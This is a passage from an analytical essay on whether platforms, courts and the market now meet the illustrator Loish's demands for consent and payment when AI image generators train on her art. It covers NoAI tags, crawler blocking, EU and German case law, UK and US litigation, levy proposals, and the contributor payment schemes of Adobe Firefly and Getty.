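DeviantArt, where Loish has had an account since her early years online, acted before ArtStation did. In November 2022 it created the "noai" tag and turned it on by default for everything its members had posted (DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022)). It also invited other sites to use the tag, but when Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular sites from an October 2024 ranking, they found it on only 17.

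ArtStation adopted the NoAI tag in December 2022 but left it off by default. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) gives two reasons for this, the fear of stifling AI research and the view that artists should be free to decide how others use their work. An artist who didn't use the tag was "neither allowing nor disallowing" training, so whether it was permitted would depend on copyright law. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which then owned ArtStation, said that blocking AI by default would prohibit uses allowed under fair use, according to Game Developer.

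The appeal to artists' freedom is weak. An artist is equally free under either default because she can change the setting, and DeviantArt had already shown that a large art site could opt artists out by default. Sweeney's point is stronger, but he assumes an answer to the legal question that ArtStation itself called unsettled.

ArtStation reversed its position after KitBash, a company that sells 3D art, bought it from Epic in August 2026. In early September it turned NoAI on for all new and existing projects, as 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports. Artists who want to allow training can switch it off. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, to block known AI crawlers while letting search engines in. It admits it can't prevent all scraping of public artwork, and it still allows AI-generated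 images.

This comes much closer to the "everything they can" that Loish asked of platforms, and for training it amounts to an opt-in. But it came late. Plunkett (2026) found in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that most professional artists' reactions fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because scrapers had already had years to copy the site.

Patreon, one of Loish's main sources of income, took a similar step in July 2026. It had Cloudflare block known AI training crawlers from every post, according to 404 Media's *Patreon Blocks Crawlers From Stealing Creators' Work for AI Training*. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, demanded consent, credit and compensation for creators, which is close to what Loish demands. But in a video that May, he had explained consent as being able to opt out, which is less than she wants.

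Blocking is stronger than a tag because it doesn't depend on the crawler complying. In tests on their own websites, Liu and colleagues found that most large AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt but that ByteDance's did not. A network-level block can stop a crawler like that if the blocking service recognises it, but the researchers found that the services' lists of crawlers were incomplete and that blocking couldn't prevent AI training by Meta or Google.

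Blocking outside crawlers also doesn't help when the platform's owner is training the AI. CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that some artists were pulling back from both platforms in November 2026, partly because of new terms proposed by their owner, Meta. The terms would let automated software collect data from business users' outside websites, including portfolios and online shops, without their permission. Meta postponed the change once, then delayed it indefinitely on 5 November, but artists kept leaving, according to a longer extract from the CNN story in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026). One of them, Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, was deleting all her Meta accounts.

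CNN interviewed just over a dozen artists, so it's unclear how many have left. Loish has posted on both sites for years and isn't known to have left either. If she left, she could lose some of the followers who buy her books and prints, and leaving wouldn't undo any training Meta had already done on her pictures.

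## Do the law and the market now offer what she asks for?

Stability AI offered its opt-out voluntarily. The European Union, where Loish works, has provided a legal right to opt out since its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Whether she is right to call AI training a breach of her copyright depends largely on two exceptions in that directive.

Unless she has agreed otherwise with a client, Loish owns the copyright in a painting as soon as she makes it, and others normally need her permission to copy it. LAION's dataset contains only links, but LAION copied the pictures when it downloaded them to score them. Developers copy them again to train models. The dispute is mostly about whether the law excuses this copying.

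### The EU's two exceptions

Both exceptions are for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, sets out the definition in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. An artist cannot opt out of this, even by contract. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved her rights. For work published online, she must do this in a machine-readable way.

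LAION's *FAQ* relies on Article 3 and its German counterpart, and claims that these rules let any organisation publish collections of links for research. This reads Article 3 too broadly, since the article doesn't cover ordinary companies.

### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION in Hamburg. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a photo agency's website in 2021 to check whether the caption fitted the picture. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it, according to Pesch's (2025) translation in *The case of LAION*.

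Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The Higher Regional Court ruled that creating the dataset was research because it was a methodical, verifiable step towards gaining knowledge later. The court explained in its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*, that companies could use the data too, but no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

The court also held that LAION could rely on the general exception in Article 4, so it mattered whether the agency's opt-out was valid. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises the reasoning. The agency's terms prohibited bots from scraping, indexing or caching the site, but they were in ordinary language and did not mention text and data mining. The court found that no software in 2021 could work out that the ban included text and data mining.

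The Hamburg court considers a reservation machine-readable if software can interpret it well enough to exclude the work automatically. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* notes that this depends on the technology available when the copying took place. Language models can now interpret ordinary sentences, so the same terms might be valid today. The lower court had already suggested this in 2024.

Courts elsewhere have differed on what counts as a valid reservation of rights. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. A Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban on scraping in a public web policy could be enough. Neither case was about AI training, but the Amsterdam ruling matters to Loish because she is a Dutch artist.

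Loish asks commercial users to write to her for a licence. Even if that request was online in 2021, it would probably have failed the Hamburg test for the same reason as the agency's terms. Better wording wouldn't have stopped LAION either, because the court also accepted the research exception, which has no opt-out. But a reservation could bind a company that later downloads her pictures from LAION's links, since the company needs its own exception.

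The ruling also goes against her demand for payment. heise online's *AI Training* reports that LAION owed Kneschke nothing for a use covered by the exception, because the legislature had chosen not to require payment.

So it is hard to call LAION's own copying a "blatant" breach under current German case law. Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*), and Hogan Lovells lists it as pending. The Hamburg judges said the exceptions can extend to AI training, but they ruled only on the creation of a dataset, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) stresses. Grünecker contrasts the case with GEMA v OpenAI, in which a Munich court held in November 2025 that a model had memorised song lyrics and that the data mining exception did not cover this. An artist who could show that a model had memorised her paintings might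 therefore have a much stronger case than Kneschke's.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the directive binds national courts, is now considering its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its news articles in the chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training on such articles requires permission, and whether the chatbot's answers can infringe the publisher's rights. The Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google.

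Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. He advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless said that the data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating and will rule later.

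Szpunar agrees with Loish that training involves copying protected works. But he thinks the exception usually allows it if developers meet two conditions, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. They may not collect works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and even ordinary terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. That would make it easier for Loish to refuse, but she would still have to act first.

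The opinion does not settle the matter. Szpunar calls some of his views on these side questions provisional. He also warns against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion, as Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor whose work he cites, points out in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026).

### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* explains that Stability AI admitted using at least some of them but denied that the training took place in the UK. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training but kept a second claim, that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store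 or reproduce Getty's pictures, though Getty won a narrow trademark point about watermarks in some of the outputs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" question. The ruling weakens Loish's claim that her art is "literally integrated" into the generators, but it did not decide whether training on pictures in Britain without consent would be lawful.

US courts decide such disputes under fair use, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them, though one stressed how little evidence of market harm the authors had offered. The main pending case on image generators is Andersen v Stability AI, which the cartoonist Sarah Andersen brought in 2023 with Kelly McKernan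 and Karla Ortiz. They are also suing Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their copyright claims proceed, including the theory that the model is itself an infringing copy. According to the law journal JIPEL, he noted that this theory depends on whether their works are inside the system in some form. In early 2026 he moved the hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), from the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Getty's separate US case against Stability AI has a trial date in January 2028, according to *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), from the same site.

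### What remains undecided

No top court in these countries is known to have ruled on whether a company may train an image generator on artists' work without permission. The judges in London and Munich reached different conclusions on whether a model contains copies of its training data. This may be because the Munich court had evidence that the chatbot could reproduce lyrics. The Andersen case may show what artists can prove about images.

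Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so being Dutch isn't enough for Loish to rely on EU law against a foreign company. LAION was easy to sue in Germany because it is based there. If a company trained its model in the US, she might have to argue about fair use instead. Szpunar discusses whether EU law can protect works against training abroad, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

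It is also unclear whether a reservation on Loish's own site covers copies that other people have posted elsewhere. Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, but a crawler may not be able to detect that a shop selling phone cases stole one of its designs.

### Should artists have to object at all?

Kunstenbond, the Dutch artists' union, argues that the EU's opt-out conflicts with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which lets authors enjoy their rights without completing any formality. An artist who must add a machine-readable notice to keep control of her pictures seems to face such a formality. A defender of the opt-out could reply that she keeps her copyright either way, and that the notice only affects how far one exception applies. That reply is legally defensible, but it would matter little to an artist who never heard about the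 notice.

The convention also restricts exceptions through the three-step test. An exception must cover a special case, must not conflict with the normal way of exploiting a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Szpunar concludes that the data mining exception can pass this test when it covers AI training.

The second step may become harder to pass as more companies pay for training data. If selling training licences is a normal way to earn money from pictures, free training competes with it. Rosati's October 2026 study with IFRRO, a federation of organisations that license text and images, found that this market is growing. More than nine in ten of the IFRRO member organisations that responded to its survey said that generative AI had already reduced earnings. These organisations have an interest in the answer, so this is weak evidence of how much any one artist has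 lost. The argument about the market is also somewhat circular, because companies have less reason to buy licences if the law lets them train for free.

Industry groups oppose broader opt-out duties. Bartłomiej Biga, an economist, defends the EU's current opt-out rule in *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta helped fund. He argues that requiring a licence for every item would create major barriers to AI development, while the opt-out leaves owners some control. He also objects to a rebuttable presumption of use, which would have courts assume a developer used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. Such a rule would help Loish a lot, since she can't inspect private datasets.

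Biga concedes that an opt-out needs clear, standardised signals to work. He also acknowledges a trade-off, in that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. His suggestion that copyright can instead protect creators at the output stage doesn't answer Loish, whose main objection is to the training itself.

In June 2026, the Dutch Council for Culture, which advises the government, proposed a levy on AI providers for the content their systems generate, with the proceeds going to the cultural sector (*Kunstzinnig boven kunstmatig*, 2026). The council welcomes licensing deals but observes that they mostly reach owners of large collections, and it wants every maker to receive something. The European Parliament had voted in March to urge new rules on AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026).

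A levy would meet Loish's demand for compensation much better than current law does, and freelancers could be paid without negotiating with AI companies. But it would not by itself let her refuse the use of her work. Refusing could even become harder if people came to see the levy as payment for unrestricted access to everyone's pictures.

### Image generators that pay their contributors

Two large picture libraries, Adobe Stock and Getty Images, have supplied training data for image generators, and their contributors receive payment. Adobe launched its generator, Firefly, in March 2023. It had trained the first version on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired. Its existing agreement with stock contributors allowed it to use their work to develop new features and services, and Adobe relied on that. It did not ask them separately about generative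 AI or let them opt out, and some complained that they had never agreed to help build a competitor.

In September 2023 Adobe paid eligible contributors a first "Firefly bonus". It based the amount on how many approved pictures each person had in the library and how many licences for those pictures had sold over twelve months. A contributor with popular pictures therefore earned more, whether or not the pictures had been especially useful for training. Adobe set these terms itself, after it had trained the model.

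Firefly would probably fail Loish's test for consent. A photographer who signed a stock agreement in 2015 agreed to let Adobe sell licences and improve its service, but could hardly have foreseen a program that makes new stock pictures. The agreement may well be enough for a court, but Loish asks commercial users to explain why and how they want to use her art before she agrees, and a general clause about new features doesn't do that. Somebody who joined Adobe Stock after Firefly's launch and read the terms could better understand what they were agreeing to, so the consent behind the library should improve as newer contributors replace older ones.

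Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images had come from AI generators, including Midjourney. People had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock and could earn the bonus for them. Midjourney was trained partly on LAION-5B, so Firefly may have been trained indirectly on work by artists who had neither consented nor been paid.

Getty launched its own generator with the chip company Nvidia in September 2023 and trained it on pictures from Getty's creative library. It promised contributors a recurring share of the revenue, with one part spread over all the files in the training set and another based on what each contributor earned from ordinary licensing. In simplified form, a contributor would receive

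payment = *P* × [*a* × (*n* / *N*) + (1 − *a*) × (*r* / *R*)]

Here *P* is the money set aside for contributors, *n* is the number of the contributor's files out of *N* in the training set, and *r* is the contributor's licensing income out of a total of *R*. *a* is the fraction of the money that Getty divides by file count. Getty's announcement gave no figure for *P* or *a*.

The first part can be small, as these invented numbers show. If Getty set aside $10 million and divided half of it equally among 100 million files, an artist with 1,000 files would get $50 from that half. Her share of the other half would depend on her sales.

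Getty does better than Adobe on payment, because contributors keep earning as long as the generator makes money. Loish never said how much would be fair, so even a small share could satisfy her in principle. Getty has much the same problem as Adobe on consent. It appears to have relied on rights that contributors had already given it, and many of them signed up long before text-to-image generators existed.

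Loish's work doesn't obviously suit either library. She sells artbooks and prints to people who like her pictures specifically, whereas a stock library mainly sells pictures that suit many customers. If her art isn't in the training data, these companies owe her nothing for it, and they have at least not used it in the way she complained about in 2022. But an artist who wanted to license her paintings for training would need a different kind of deal.

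Such a deal might not pay the right person either, because licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, which may be a publisher or another company. Rijo (2026) describes a paper on this problem in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Loish presumably still holds the rights to most of her personal paintings, but if she transferred the rights to some of the characters she designed for games and toys, her former clients could license those pictures for training and keep the money.
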